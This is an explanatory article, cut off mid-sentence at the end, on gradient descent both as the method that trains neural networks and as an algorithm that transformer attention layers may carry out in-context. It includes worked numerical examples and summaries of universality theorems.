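# Gradient descent as a training method and as an algorithm that networks learn to run

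## What are the two kinds of learning, and why compare them?

Gradient descent is a method for finding the minimum of a function by repeatedly taking small steps in the direction in which the function falls fastest. The French mathematician Augustin-Louis Cauchy proposed it in 1847, and today some version of it trains almost every neural network, including the language models behind chatbots. A model's weights normally stay fixed after training, but a language model can still get better at a task when its input contains a few worked examples of that task. Since about 2022, researchers have been asking whether this second kind of learning might also be gradient descent, carried out by the network's layers as they process the input.

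### One step of gradient descent by hand

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. The loss is a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on some data. The gradient is a list of slopes, one per parameter, and each slope is the rate at which the loss changes when that parameter increases slightly. Gradient descent (GD) multiplies each slope by a small constant, the learning rate, and subtracts the result from its parameter. It then computes the gradient at the new parameter values and repeats the update.

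The smallest possible case has one parameter, W, and the model y = Wx. Take two data points, (1, 2) and (2, 4), start at W = 0, and set the learning rate to 0.2. The loss is half the average squared error:

L = (1/2N) Σ (Wx − y)²

and its slope with respect to W is

(1/N) Σ (Wx − y)x.

At W = 0 the model outputs 0 for every input, so the errors are −2 and −4. Multiplying each error by its x gives −2 and −8, which average −5. This is the slope of the loss, and because it is negative, the loss falls as W rises. The step is −0.2 × −5 = 1, which takes W from 0 to 1 and the loss from 5 to 1.25. At a new input, x = 3, the prediction moves from 0 to 3. The data follow y = 2x, so the right answer is 6 and one step has moved the prediction halfway there.

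A second step would cover half of the remaining distance. With a learning rate of 0.4, the first step would have landed exactly on W = 2, and with any rate above 0.8, each step would overshoot by more than the last. In a model with many parameters, the loss can be steep in one direction and nearly flat in another, so no single rate suits both.

*Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2023) uses the same loss and the same step as this toy example, but with W as a matrix instead of a single number. It compares them with the arithmetic inside a transformer, the network design behind most language models.

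Computing the slope over a whole dataset takes a lot of computation when the dataset is a large part of the internet. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) instead computes each step from one example or a small batch. In the toy example, the point (1, 2) alone would move W by 0.4 and the point (2, 4) alone would move it by 1.6. The full step is the average of the two, 1.0. Practitioners mostly use refinements such as Adam, which adjusts the step size for each parameter using a running record of past gradients.

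The slope in the toy example can be written in one line, but in a deep network the slope for an early weight depends on everything the network computes after it. Backpropagation computes all the slopes in one backward pass. It applies the chain rule layer by layer, from the output to the input, and reuses each layer's result for the layer before it. Backpropagation only computes the gradient, which GD or SGD then uses to update the weights. The ordinary run from input to output is called the forward pass.

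### Inside a transformer

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation. The transformer's input is a sequence of tokens, which in text are words or pieces of words. The network turns each token into a vector (512 numbers in the base model), and a stack of layers then transforms these vectors. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately.

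Attention goes as follows. From every token's vector, three learned matrices produce three new vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update one token, the layer takes the dot product of that token's query with every key, which gives one score per token. A function named softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the output is the sum of the values under those weights. For all tokens at once,

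attention = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V,

where the rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values and d is the length of a key. In models that generate text, a mask hides the tokens that come later. Each layer runs several such operations, or heads, side by side (eight in the base model).

Linear attention leaves out the softmax. If two tokens have scores of 1 and 2, softmax attention weights their values by about 0.27 and 0.73, while linear attention just multiplies the values by 1 and 2. The weights no longer add up to 1 and can even be negative, which sounds like a defect. The gain is in the algebra. Without the softmax the brackets can move:

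Σ v(k · q) = (Σ v kᵀ) q.

The sum on the right is a matrix that does not depend on the query. Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues (2020), in *Transformers are RNNs*, used this to make generation faster. Their model stores the matrix and adds one term to it per token, whereas ordinary attention goes back over the whole sequence. On very long sequences it generated output up to 4,000 times faster. Their version still passes queries and keys through a fixed function and divides by a normalising sum. von Oswald and colleagues remove both steps, keep plain dot products, and show that a single layer of this simpler form can reproduce a step of GD exactly. Its matrix gains one term per example, much like a weight matrix in training.

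The MLP is simpler. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, sets negative entries to zero, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. It gives the transformer much of its ability to compute nonlinear functions.

Both parts add their output to the token's vector instead of replacing it, so the vector carries a running total through the layers, called the residual stream. Course notes from the Bau Lab credit the idea to a post by the AI company Anthropic on its Transformer Circuits Thread. A stack of layers that each add a correction resembles a series of gradient steps that each add a change to W. This resemblance alone proves nothing, since every network with this kind of addition has it, but it is why people match layers to steps.

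### Learning from the input

In 2020 OpenAI trained GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, and Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, tested what it could do from its input alone. In-context learning is a model's improvement on a task through examples in its input, while its weights stay fixed. Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, give a text prompt that shows it well:

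maison → house, chat → cat, chien →

A good continuation is "dog", although the prompt nowhere mentions French or translation. A numerical prompt can have the same form:

1 → 2, 2 → 4, 3 →

The correct continuation is 6. The two data points and the test input are the same as in the worked example above, but now a trained network receives them as input.

GPT-3 answered more questions correctly on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, when its input included examples, even though its weights stayed the same. It got 64.3% right with an instruction and no examples (zero-shot), 68.0% with one example (one-shot), and 71.2% with as many as fitted in the input (few-shot, typically 10 to 100).

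It is less clear whether this counts as "learning". Brown and colleagues say in a footnote that their term leaves open whether the model learns a task afresh from the examples or only recognises one from its training. The French prompt looks like a case of recognition. Two word pairs cannot teach anyone the French for "dog", so the model must have learned the word from its training text, and the examples only narrowed down the task.

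Numerical prompts allow a cleaner test. Garg and colleagues trained a transformer on prompts built from random linear functions with 20-dimensional inputs, then tested it on new functions. With 40 examples in the prompt, its normalised squared error was below 0.001. Training had used about 32 million random functions, and even the best match among them would have given an error of around 0.2. The network must therefore have been working out the answer from the examples rather than looking up a stored function.

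"In-context learning" can also be used more loosely to mean any benefit a model gets from earlier text. Current work measures both senses. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) combines the loss on the next token, a score computed from token losses, and accuracy with a few examples in the prompt. The narrower sense is more useful for a comparison with gradient descent, because gradient descent needs examples with answers.

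### A loop inside a loop

Training, or outer learning, sets the weights over many steps. Vaswani and colleagues trained their base model for 100,000 steps, and Garg and colleagues trained their regression model for 500,000, using 64 new prompts in each step. Inner learning happens in one forward pass and doesn't change the weights. Brown and colleagues call these the outer loop and the inner loop.

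W was the model's only parameter in the worked example, but when a transformer processes the prompt 1 → 2, 2 → 4, 3 →, none of its weights is W. Its weights are fixed, and they also have to work for the next prompt, which may follow y = −5x. If the transformer does run GD on its input, the update from W = 0 to W = 1 happens implicitly in the vectors that pass through the layers, and it is lost when the pass ends.

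The outer loss is a function of the transformer's weights and scores the network's outputs over many sequences. The inner loss, if there is one, scores W on the examples in a single prompt. We know that training minimises the outer loss by gradient steps because the training code specifies them. It is a hypothesis about what the trained weights compute that the forward pass also minimises an inner loss by gradient steps.

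The inner learning algorithm is whatever procedure a trained network uses to turn the examples into a prediction. Gradient descent is one of many procedures that could do this. On the numerical prompt, one gradient step from zero at rate 0.2 gives 3, copying the answer of the nearest example gives 4, and solving for the best-fitting line (least squares) gives 6. Researchers can therefore compare a network's outputs with those of each candidate, though two different procedures may still agree on most prompts.

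The idea of training a network to learn, called meta-learning, is much older than the transformer. Von Oswald and colleagues trace it to work published in 1987 by Jürgen Schmidhuber and, separately, by Geoffrey Hinton and David Plaut. Much of the field separates slow learning from fast learning, with slowly changing parameters preparing the network to adapt quickly when the task changes. Schmidhuber's "fast weights" of 1992 are an example, and in 2021 Imanol Schlag and colleagues showed that they are equivalent to linear attention. Another branch, MAML (Chelsea Finn and colleagues, 2017), trains a network's starting weights so that a few ordinary gradient steps are enough for a new task. The inner learning is gradient descent because the designers built it in. GPT-3's designers did not build in an inner learning algorithm, so if it has one, it came from training to predict text.

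### Two kinds of model

Much of the evidence that transformers run GD internally comes from regression-trained transformers, which have never processed language. They learn only from sequences of input-output pairs that a program generates from synthetic tasks, such as random linear functions. Garg and colleagues trained one with 12 layers and 9.5 million parameters. Von Oswald and colleagues used a simpler setup in which many of the networks consist only of linear attention, each token holds both an input and its output, and the loss counts only the prediction for the final query.

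A language model learns to predict the next token of ordinary text. Some of that text may be lists of translated words or sums with their answers, but most of it is not, and the model's in-context learning is a by-product of this training. Why it appears is still an open question. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, lists both its emergence in training and how it works as topics to explore.

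Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, object to treating a regression-trained network and a language model as the same thing. The regression-trained network is trained on the same family of tasks it is tested on, and it learns to expect a fixed format of pairs followed by a query. Neither is true of a language model. They consider it misleading to use "transformer" and "in-context learning" for both without saying which is meant. A tutorial from ICLR Blogposts (2024) that reproduces the main regression results similarly ends by cautioning that the findings result from the simplified set-up, with its linear functions, squared error and linear attention.

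The objection seems right, but the small models are still useful. With random linear functions, a researcher knows the correct answer and the best possible algorithm, and can check the weights against a formula, which no one can do for a prompt about French nouns. Such an experiment shows that transformer layers can run a given algorithm and that gradient training can find it, at least when the training data contain only these functions. Researchers need separate experiments on language models to learn whether training on text finds the same algorithm, but the regression results hold even if those experiments don't find it.

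Comparing the two kinds of learning involves three questions. Can networks trained by gradient descent learn everything that other methods can? Do trained networks really run gradient descent on the examples in their input, or do they do something else that produces similar outputs? If they do run gradient descent, can one theory cover both the training and the algorithm the networks learn from it?

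## How universal is gradient-based training?

People who call gradient descent universal may mean that a neural network can represent any function, that gradient descent can learn any function that another method can, or just that almost everyone trains networks this way. Mathematicians proved the first claim in 1989. The proofs of the second rely on networks that nobody would train in practice.

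### Representing a function and finding it

A neural network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a closed, bounded region as closely as one likes, provided the layer is wide enough. This is the universal approximation theorem, which Finn and Levine review in *Meta-Learning and Universality* (2017). The theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist but gives no method for finding them.

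Finding the best weights for a network can be very hard. Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning*, cite a 1992 proof by Blum and Rivest that this is NP-hard even for a network with two hidden units, and even when a network of the same shape produced the labels. No one knows an algorithm that solves every case of an NP-hard problem in polynomial time, meaning a number of steps that grows like a fixed power of the problem's size (n³, say).

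Those are worst cases, and real training goes much better, though for a while no theory explained why. Earlier proofs that GD can fit a deep network to n training examples required at least n⁸ parameters, according to *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima for Generalizable Deep Neural Networks* (2019). For 50,000 images that is about 4 × 10³⁷ parameters, whereas people were already training image classifiers with 11 million. The 2019 paper reduces the requirement to roughly n, up to logarithmic factors. However, a network that fits its training data perfectly may still do no better than chance on new inputs.

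### What people train with

Nearly all published recipes for training large language models use gradients. DeepSeek trained its V3 model (2024) with AdamW, a version of Adam that also shrinks the weights slightly at every step. Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2 (2025), an open model with about a trillion parameters, with a variant of Muon, an optimiser that evens out the update to each weight matrix so that a few directions don't dominate it. Both optimisers start from the gradient that backpropagation computes, but they transform it differently before updating the weights. The companies that make the leading closed models publish much less about their training.

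Models can be trained without backpropagation. An evolution strategy makes many copies of a model, adds random noise to the weights of each copy, scores them all, and moves the original towards the copies that scored well. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) used this method to fine-tune language models with up to 8 billion parameters, and beat two standard reinforcement-learning methods on an arithmetic puzzle. The models it started from had already been trained with gradients. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) also trained recurrent language models from scratch. Although these methods are called "gradient-free", their averaged update is an estimate of the gradient of the noise-averaged score.

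So the popularity of gradient-based training is mostly evidence that it is computationally efficient and convenient. It doesn't establish whether there are learnable functions that gradient-based training can't learn.

### A network that runs another algorithm while it trains

Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, proved a strong universality result for SGD. In their setting, someone draws a yes/no function of n bits from a known collection and keeps it secret. The learner sees inputs with correct labels and must then label new inputs. The function is secret because a designer who knew it could set the weights to compute it without training.

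Suppose some algorithm reaches accuracy α on this task in polynomial time, using a polynomial number of examples. Then SGD can train some polynomial-size network, from particular starting weights, to accuracy α minus an amount that vanishes as n grows. SGD uses one example per step and a polynomial number of steps. The starting weights depend on the algorithm but not on the secret function.

The proof constructs an unusual network. A learning algorithm repeatedly reads an example and updates its memory, so the network needs one part for computation and another for memory. The computation part is a logic circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates built from neurons. SGD would normally change this circuit's weights. Abbe and Sandon prevent this by using an activation function that is flat for inputs above 3/2 or below −3/2, and ensuring that every neuron in the circuit receives inputs in those ranges.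 The function's slope there is zero, so SGD never changes these weights.

The memory stores each bit as the sign of a weight. Control neurons can block the path from that weight to the output, which makes the weight's gradient zero and leaves the bit unchanged. If the path is open and the network's answer is wrong, the learning rate is exactly large enough for the step to flip the weight's sign. If the answer is right, the loss is already at its minimum, so every gradient is zero and nothing is written. During the learning phase, the network therefore takes a random bit as its guess and outputs the opposite. When the guess is correct, which happens half of the time, the output is wrong and SGD writes the example and its true label into memory. The network thus needs about twice as many examples as the original algorithm.

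SGD does almost none of the learning here. It serves as a way of writing bits to memory, and the circuit that someone built into the starting weights does the rest. (Some transformers can simulate the training of another network in their forward pass, which is a related trick with a different writing mechanism.)

Abbe and Sandon acknowledge that their construction is impractical. With their choice of activation function, the network needs at least 10⁷⁹ memory units, which still counts as polynomial because the number doesn't grow with n. A different activation function would reduce that to about a thousand. The construction also works with small errors in every weight at every step, so it doesn't require infinitely precise arithmetic.

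### When averaging hides the answer

The same paper has a negative result for GD with very large batches and a little noise. The standard example is parity. Each input bit is +1 or −1, and the label is the product of the bits in a secret subset. If the subset is {1, 3}, the label is x₁x₃.

Parity is easy to learn with the right algorithm. If we rewrite the bits as 0 and 1, the product becomes a sum modulo 2. Each example is then a linear equation in the unknown subset, and slightly more than n examples are enough to solve for it. The emulating network can also learn parity by storing examples until they span the space of inputs, then expressing each new input as a combination of stored ones and combining their labels in the same way.

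Gradient descent can't store individual examples when it receives only an average over them. It makes small changes to the weights that increase the correlation between the network's output and the labels. For parity, there is usually no such change, because the parity of even a slightly different subset is uncorrelated with the correct one. For example, the product of x₁x₂ and x₁x₃ is x₂x₃, which is +1 as often as −1. A network that computes x₁x₃ when the target is x₁x₂ therefore has half of the subset right, but its output is still uncorrelated with the labels.

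Abbe and Sandon measure this with cross-predictability. Draw two functions F and F′ independently from the collection, average the product of their labels over the inputs, square the result, and average over the draws:

CP = E over F, F′ of [ (E over X of F(X)F′(X))² ].

If the collection has only one function, CP is 1. If the functions are completely random and the inputs uniform, CP is 2⁻ⁿ, the lowest possible value. For noisy GD with a batch of m fresh examples per step, the chance of labelling a new input correctly is at most

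1/2 + (JF/σ) · (1/m + CP)^(1/4).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise added to each weight at each step. JF, the "junk flow", is the learning rate times the length of the average gradient, summed over all steps of a training run in which coin flips replace all the labels. JF depends on the network and its starting weights, but not on the function to be learned.

The proof compares a training run on the true labels with a run on the coin flips. When CP is low, the average gradients in the two runs are nearly the same for most target functions, and a tiny amount of noise hides the remaining difference. The final weights therefore have almost the same probability distribution in both runs. A network trained on coin flips gets half of the new labels right, so the network trained on the true labels can't do much better.

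### Parity with 50 inputs

If the label is the product of 2 secret inputs out of n = 50, there are 1,225 possible pairs. Two random draws give the same pair with probability 1/1,225. The correlation between the two labels is 1 if the pairs match and 0 otherwise, so CP is 1/1,225. If the label is a product of 10 inputs, there are about 10.3 billion possible subsets, and CP is about 1 in 10 billion.

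With an infinite batch, the last factor in the bound is the fourth root of CP, about 0.17 for the pair and 0.003 for the ten inputs. The bound reaches 100% accuracy, and so excludes nothing, once JF/σ is about 3 for the pair or 160 for the ten, and an ordinary training run could exceed both values. Abbe and Sandon have a tighter version for parities, with a square root in place of the fourth root, but the theorem is mainly about what happens as n grows. If the number of inputs in the product grows with n, CP falls faster than any polynomial, and a polynomial number of steps can't make up for it. If the number stays fixed, GD can succeed, because a designer can put every candidate product into the first layer and leave GD to pick out the right one. With 50 inputs, this takes 1,225 units for products of two and about 10 billion for products of ten.

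For a random subset of any size and large enough n, GD with fewer than 2^(n/10) steps can't beat a coin flip by more than 2^(−n/10), even if the noise is exponentially small. The linear-equation method could round away the same amount of noise on the labels.

The batch size matters as well. With m = 1 the bracket in the bound is at least 1 and the bound is usually useless, as it has to be if single-example SGD can learn parity. With m = 1,000, the 1/m term swamps the tiny CP of the ten-input product, and the last factor climbs from 0.003 back to 0.18. It would take batches of billions for the bound to reflect how hard the ten-input problem is. (That doesn't mean GD with batches of 1,000 will solve it. The bound just doesn't rule it out.)

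### Precision decides more than randomness

Abbe and colleagues showed in 2021 that whether SGD and GD are universal depends on the precision of the arithmetic, so an explanation based only on SGD's randomness and GD's averaging is at best incomplete. Here, ρ is the precision of the gradient, so that d bits give ρ = 2⁻ᵈ, and b is the batch size.

They compare SGD with PAC learning and statistical query (SQ) learning. PAC learning, as they use the term, covers any method that works from individual examples. SQ methods can query only averages over the data, such as the share of cases in which the first bit is 1 and the label is 0, and the answers may be slightly off. SQ methods can't learn parities efficiently, for much the same reason that noisy GD can't.

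A gradient step can answer such a query. Take the model

f(x) = 1 − wΦ(x),

where Φ(x) is 1 if the first bit of x is 1 and 0 otherwise, and start at w = 0. The model outputs 1 for every input. On examples with label 1 the error is zero and so is the slope. On examples with label 0, the slope of half the squared error is −Φ(x). One step at learning rate 1 therefore leaves w equal to the share of the batch with first bit 1 and label 0. By chaining models like this, SGD can imitate any SQ method at any batch size.

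To go further, the network has to extract single examples. In a batch of b examples, the share that meets some condition is a multiple of 1/b, so the network can recover the exact number of such examples if the rounding error is small enough. It then adds conditions one by one, using a fresh batch each time, until exactly one example in a batch meets them all, and reads off that example's remaining bits. Once it can extract examples, it can run any algorithm that learns from them.

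This works whenever bρ is below 1/8. A batch of 1,000 needs 13 bits of precision and a batch of a million needs 23, so much larger batches need only a little more precision. Once b is well above log(n)/ρ², however, SGD can do no more than SQ methods. With 7 bits, for example, SGD is universal for batches of up to 15 and not universal for batches far above 16,000 times log n. Whether it is universal between the two thresholds is an open question.

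Full-batch GD, which uses all m examples of a fixed training set in every step, is also universal if ρ is below 1/(8m). For 50,000 examples, 19 bits of precision are enough. Universality therefore doesn't require choosing examples at random, and the claim that SGD is universal but GD is not holds only at low precision. Full-batch GD does need more precision as the training set grows, while the precision SGD needs depends only on its batch size. Abbe and colleagues leave open whether a larger network or more steps could compensate for fixed precision in the full-batch case.

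These thresholds describe networks designed to extract examples from gradients. Ordinary networks have no mechanism for that, so the thresholds shouldn't be used to choose a number format for training.

### Adding a training algorithm to an existing network

Welper (2020), in *Universality of Gradient Descent Neural Network Training*, asks whether one can extend a given network so that it trains well. If some algorithm, even a slow global search, can compute good weights for the network from the training data, Welper can add fewer than 12 layers so that gradient training of the extended network makes the original network produce the outputs it would have with those weights.

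The first training step copies the labels into a set of extra weights and flips a switch so that a simulated computer (formally a Turing machine) takes over the output. Each later step moves the simulation forward by one state. When the simulation halts, a last step flips the switch back, and the original network reads its weights from the simulated memory. The gradient never passes through the original network. Training takes one more step than the algorithm.

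The method differs from ordinary gradient descent in several ways. It restricts some of the weights to a simplex, a higher-dimensional triangle whose corners stand for states of the machine, and uses a variant of gradient descent (the Frank-Wolfe algorithm) that here jumps from corner to corner. Special operations stop the gradient from flowing in some directions. In the compact version of the network, the loss can also go up during training. Welper has another version in which the loss never rises, but it needs a layer wide enough to list every possible state of the machine. Welper admits that one could then just as well store a table of all possible inputs and outputs.

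### One gradient step from a learned starting point

Finn and Levine have a result more closely related to in-context learning. MAML learns only a network's starting weights, so all adaptation to a new task happens through ordinary GD. The alternative is a network that takes the whole dataset and a test input x* and outputs a prediction. Such a network could in principle implement any learning procedure, so one might expect MAML to be more limited.

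Finn and Levine prove that gradient descent is universal, at least in what it can represent. For any target function of a single training example (x, y) and a test input x*, there is a sufficiently deep ReLU network (one whose neurons output zero for negative inputs) with starting weights from which one gradient step on (x, y) brings the output at x* as close to the target as desired.

The obstacle is that one gradient step on one example changes a weight matrix very little. The change is the outer product of two vectors, a matrix of rank one, so it adds only one direction. Finn and Levine get round this by putting N matrices in a row with nothing nonlinear between them. Each gets its own rank-one change, and their product can change by rank N. If we ignore terms in α², where α is the learning rate, the part of the signal that carries the information at the test input is

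z* = −α Σᵢ Aᵢ e(y) · (Bᵢφ(x))ᵀ(Bᵢφ(x*)).

Here φ computes features of an input, e(y) is an error signal that carries the label, and the matrices Aᵢ and Bᵢ come from the starting weights. Each term weights something computed from the label by a dot product between the training input and the test input, the same way linear attention weights its values. The rest of the network then only has to decode z*, which it can do by the universal approximation theorem.

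With several training examples, one gradient step can approximate any learning procedure that ignores their order. It can't approximate procedures that depend on order, because the gradient is an average over the examples. The loss also has to pass enough information about the label into the gradient, which squared error and cross-entropy do but some other losses don't.

The theorem shows that suitable starting weights exist, but not whether meta-training finds them. Finn and Levine's experiments are more useful on that point. Networks with MAML's starting weights resisted overfitting to tiny datasets, even after many more gradient steps than in meta-training. They also did better than networks that read in the whole dataset when tasks fell outside the range of their training. If both kinds of network can represent the same procedures, the advantage must come from which procedures training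 tends to find.

### What happens with ordinary starting weights

The proofs of Abbe and Sandon and of Welper depend on constructed starting weights. Abbe and colleagues don't think modern deep learning behaves like their constructions, and they warn against using the theorems to explain its success. They also point out that no single network can be universal in the sense of matching every learning algorithm. For any efficiently computable function, there is a trivial learning algorithm that ignores the data and returns that function, so a universal network would have to learn every efficiently computable function, which is impossible under standard cryptographic assumptions. Their theorem instead provides a different network for each algorithm.

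An earlier paper, *Provable limitations of deep learning* (Abbe and Sandon, 2018), includes a small experiment with a normal network. The inputs were images of a 13 × 13 grid, with each square black with probability 1/2, and the label was whether the number of black squares was odd or even. The network had three hidden layers of 128 units and random starting weights. After up to 80 passes of SGD through 1,000 training images, it fitted the training set but did no better than chance on new images. The linear-equation method has only 169 unknowns here, so 1,000 examples are plenty for it. SGD with specially built starting weights could also have solved the same kind of problem.

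This is one network and one dataset, so it is an illustration more than a test. A symmetry argument is stronger. If the starting weights are independent and random, with the same distribution for every input, a particular secret subset is as hard to learn as a random subset of the same size. So if noisy GD fails on random subsets from every starting point, it will typically fail on a particular one from a random start. In the 2020 paper, Abbe and Sandon conjecture that random starting weights are enough to cause the failure even without noise during training.

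Abbe and Sandon guess that ordinary networks learn to recognise images because images, unlike parity, have simple features that correlate with the answer. The objects in a picture correlate with whether it was taken outdoors, which correlates with whether the top left pixel is sky blue, and a random network is likely to compute something that correlates slightly with that pixel. GD then has something to improve. This is plausible, but they didn't measure the cross-predictability of any image task, and a high value wouldn't guarantee success. They describe a collection that yields a constant function with probability about 2/ln(n) and a completely random function otherwise. Its cross-predictability shrinks very slowly, roughly as 1/ln²(n), but no efficient method can learn the random functions, which make up nearly all of the collection.

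Theorems about more realistic networks are much narrower. Vempala and Wilmes (2018), in *Gradient Descent for One-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*, prove nearly matching upper and lower bounds for networks with one hidden layer in which GD trains only the output weights. They also observed that when a network with random weights generates the data, small-batch SGD seems to learn it reliably to almost zero error, and does so faster if the trained network is larger than the one that generated the data. Abbe and colleagues mention two results from 2021 about excluding more unusual starting points. Requiring the network's output to be near zero at the start can change what GD can learn, and certain regularity conditions on the architecture and starting weights limit it to functions with a hierarchical structure. It is still an open question which restriction would fit the networks people actually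 train, and what those networks could then learn.

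## How can an attention layer carry out a gradient step?

The gradient step in Finn and Levine's proof has the same form as linear attention. Von Oswald and colleagues made the match exact by constructing weights with which a single layer of linear attention makes the same prediction as one step of gradient descent on the examples in its input. Schlag and colleagues had already built an error-correcting update into a modified version of linear attention, but von Oswald and colleagues' construction needs only the standard form.

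### Changing the labels instead of the weights

For the linear model y = Wx and N examples, one step of GD with learning rate η changes the weights by

ΔW = −(η/N) Σ (Wxᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢᵀ.

Each term multiplies the prediction error on one example by that example's input.

A transformer can't apply this change directly, because W isn't one of its weights. However, the loss depends only on the differences between predictions and labels, and raising a prediction has the same effect on the difference as lowering the label by the same amount:

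(W + ΔW)xᵢ − yᵢ = Wxᵢ − (yᵢ − ΔWxᵢ).

The network can therefore leave W unchanged and replace every label yᵢ with yᵢ − ΔWxᵢ. With the data (1, 2) and (2, 4), the first step raised W from 0 to 1. If we instead keep W at 0 and subtract 1 × x from each label, the labels 2 and 4 become 1 and 2. The loss is then (1 + 4)/4 = 1.25, the same as after the weight step. The new labels are residuals, the parts of the original labels that the model doesn't yet predict.

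This form suits a transformer, which has the labels in its input and adds a correction to every token's vector at each layer.

### The four matrices

In the construction, each example is one token that holds the input and its label side by side, eⱼ = (xⱼ, yⱼ). The query token holds the test input and a zero. A layer of linear attention with one head updates every token by

eⱼ ← eⱼ + P Σ vᵢ (kᵢ · qⱼ),

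where P, the projection matrix, acts on the summed values before the layer adds them to the token. To imitate GD, the layer has to change the label entry by −ΔWxⱼ, which is

(η/N) Σ (W₀xᵢ − yᵢ)(xᵢ · xⱼ).

W₀ is the starting value of W. The two sums match if the score kᵢ · qⱼ is the dot product of the two inputs, the value vᵢ is the prediction error, and P supplies the factor η/N. These matrices do that (a semicolon separates the rows of blocks, and I is the identity matrix):

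| Matrix | Blocks | What it does to a token (x, y) |
|---|---|---|
| Key | [I 0; 0 0] | keeps the input: (x, 0) |
| Query | [I 0; 0 0] | keeps the input: (x, 0) |
| Value | [0 0; W₀ −I] | computes the error: (0, W₀x − y) |
| Projection | (η/N) I | multiplies the sum by the step size |

The value vectors are zero in the entries that held the inputs, so the update changes only the labels and leaves the inputs intact for the next layer. Other matrices would work equally well, because the output depends on only two products: the projection matrix times the value matrix, and the transposed key matrix times the query matrix. Doubling one and halving the other leaves the output unchanged.

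The layer updates every token, but only the examples supply keys and values, because the query token has no true label. The query token's label entry starts at −W₀x (zero if W₀ is zero), and the layer subtracts ΔWx from it. The result is the negative of the prediction, so a final multiplication by −1 gives (W₀ + ΔW)x.

### Two layers by hand

With two examples and a learning rate of 0.2, the projection is 0.2/2 = 0.1. Set W₀ = 0, so that each value is just the label with a minus sign. The query token is (3, 0), and its scores with the two examples are 3 × 1 = 3 and 3 × 2 = 6. The layer adds

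0.1 × (−2 × 3 − 4 × 6) = −3

to its label entry. After the sign change, the prediction is 3, the same as from the weight step. The same layer also updates the two examples. The token (1, 2) has scores 1 and 2, so its label changes by 0.1 × (−2 × 1 − 4 × 2) = −1, and the label of (2, 4) changes by −2.

A second layer with the same weights works on the labels 1 and 2. It adds 0.1 × (−1 × 3 − 2 × 6) = −1.5 to the query token, which brings the prediction to 4.5. A second step of GD moves W from 1 to 1.5, which gives the same prediction.

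| | First example | Second example | Query token | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | (1, 2) | (2, 4) | (3, 0) | 0 |
| After one layer | (1, 1) | (2, 2) | (3, −3) | 3 |
| After two layers | (1, 0.5) | (2, 1) | (3, −4.5) | 4.5 |

K layers perform K steps in this way. Here each layer halves the residuals, so ten layers would predict 5.994. Each layer has its own projection matrix, so the learning rate can differ between layers. With a projection of 0.2, the first layer alone would predict 6.

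The query token must not supply a key and a value. Doing so would be harmless in the first layer, where the token's label entry is zero. But the entry is −3 in the second layer, so that layer would treat the token as a third example, (3, −3), and predict 1.8 instead of 4.5.

If the product of the key and query matrices is a matrix Γ instead of the identity, the score becomes xᵢᵀΓxⱼ and the layer carries out preconditioned gradient descent. This method rescales the gradient with a matrix to allow for the shape of the loss, which helps when no single learning rate suits every direction. *On the Robustness of Transformers against Context Hijacking for Linear Classification* (2025) proves that L layers of linear attention can perform L such steps from any starting weights, with a different Γ in each layer.

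### What the construction assumes

The match is exact only under conditions that ordinary transformers don't meet.

The projection contains a fixed value of η/N, but the number of examples varies from prompt to prompt. A value of 0.1 means a learning rate of 0.2 for two examples but 2 for twenty. If a prompt repeated the two examples ten times each, the first layer would predict 30, and every further layer would make the error four times larger. If the inputs and labels were instead ten times as large, the first layer would predict 3,000 instead of 60.

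Dropping the softmax is a bigger departure from standard transformers. When a score s is close to zero, eˢ is close to 1 + s, so a softmax head gives each value a constant weight plus a small part that grows with the score. Von Oswald and colleagues cancel the constant by adding a second head with the opposite effect. But softmax weights always add up to 1, so the remaining weight on each value is proportional to its score minus the average score. This is nearly right for many random inputs centred on zero. In the two-point example, though, the scores are 3 and 6 and their average is 4.5, so the labels would get weights in the ratio −1 to 1 instead of 1 to 2.

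In most prompts an input and its answer are separate tokens, and the layer that takes the gradient step can't multiply them together until they share one. An earlier attention layer can join them if every token also carries a code for its position. Each token's key is its own position and its query is the next position, so the query matches only the token to its right. The earlier layer then copies that token's content into the space that held the position code. The sequence 1, 2, 2, 4, 3 yields the correct pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), but also the false pairs (2, 2) and (4, 3), because the layer pairs each answer with the token after it, just as it does each input. Von Oswald and colleagues suggest a further layer that sets the false pairs to zero.

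With the mask that text-generating models use, the copying would have to run from left to right. The mask also makes the later gradient steps inexact. The first step is still exact for the query token, which comes last and receives all the examples. But the token (1, 2) now receives only itself, so its label falls to 1.8 instead of 1. The second layer uses that wrong residual and predicts 4.74 instead of 4.5.

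### A longer construction from standard parts

Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, studied the same question in parallel and avoided several of these conditions. Their transformer has softmax attention, MLPs and a causal mask, and it takes inputs and labels as separate tokens. It also stores the model's weights w explicitly in the vectors that pass through the layers, rather than only changing the labels.

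The paper first shows that one transformer layer can do any of a few basic operations, such as copying numbers from an earlier token, applying a linear map, or multiplying two stored matrices. It then chains these operations to process one example. The network copies the input x next to its label y, computes w·x, subtracts y, and multiplies the result by x. Next it writes w, subtracts a term that shrinks the weights, takes the step, copies the new weights to the next input, and computes the prediction there. Each operation uses one layer, so one step on one example takes nine layers.

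Attention with softmax can copy numbers precisely, because a very high score gives nearly all the weight to one token. Multiplying two numbers within a token is harder. Akyürek and colleagues use the curve of GeLU, a smooth activation function common in MLPs:

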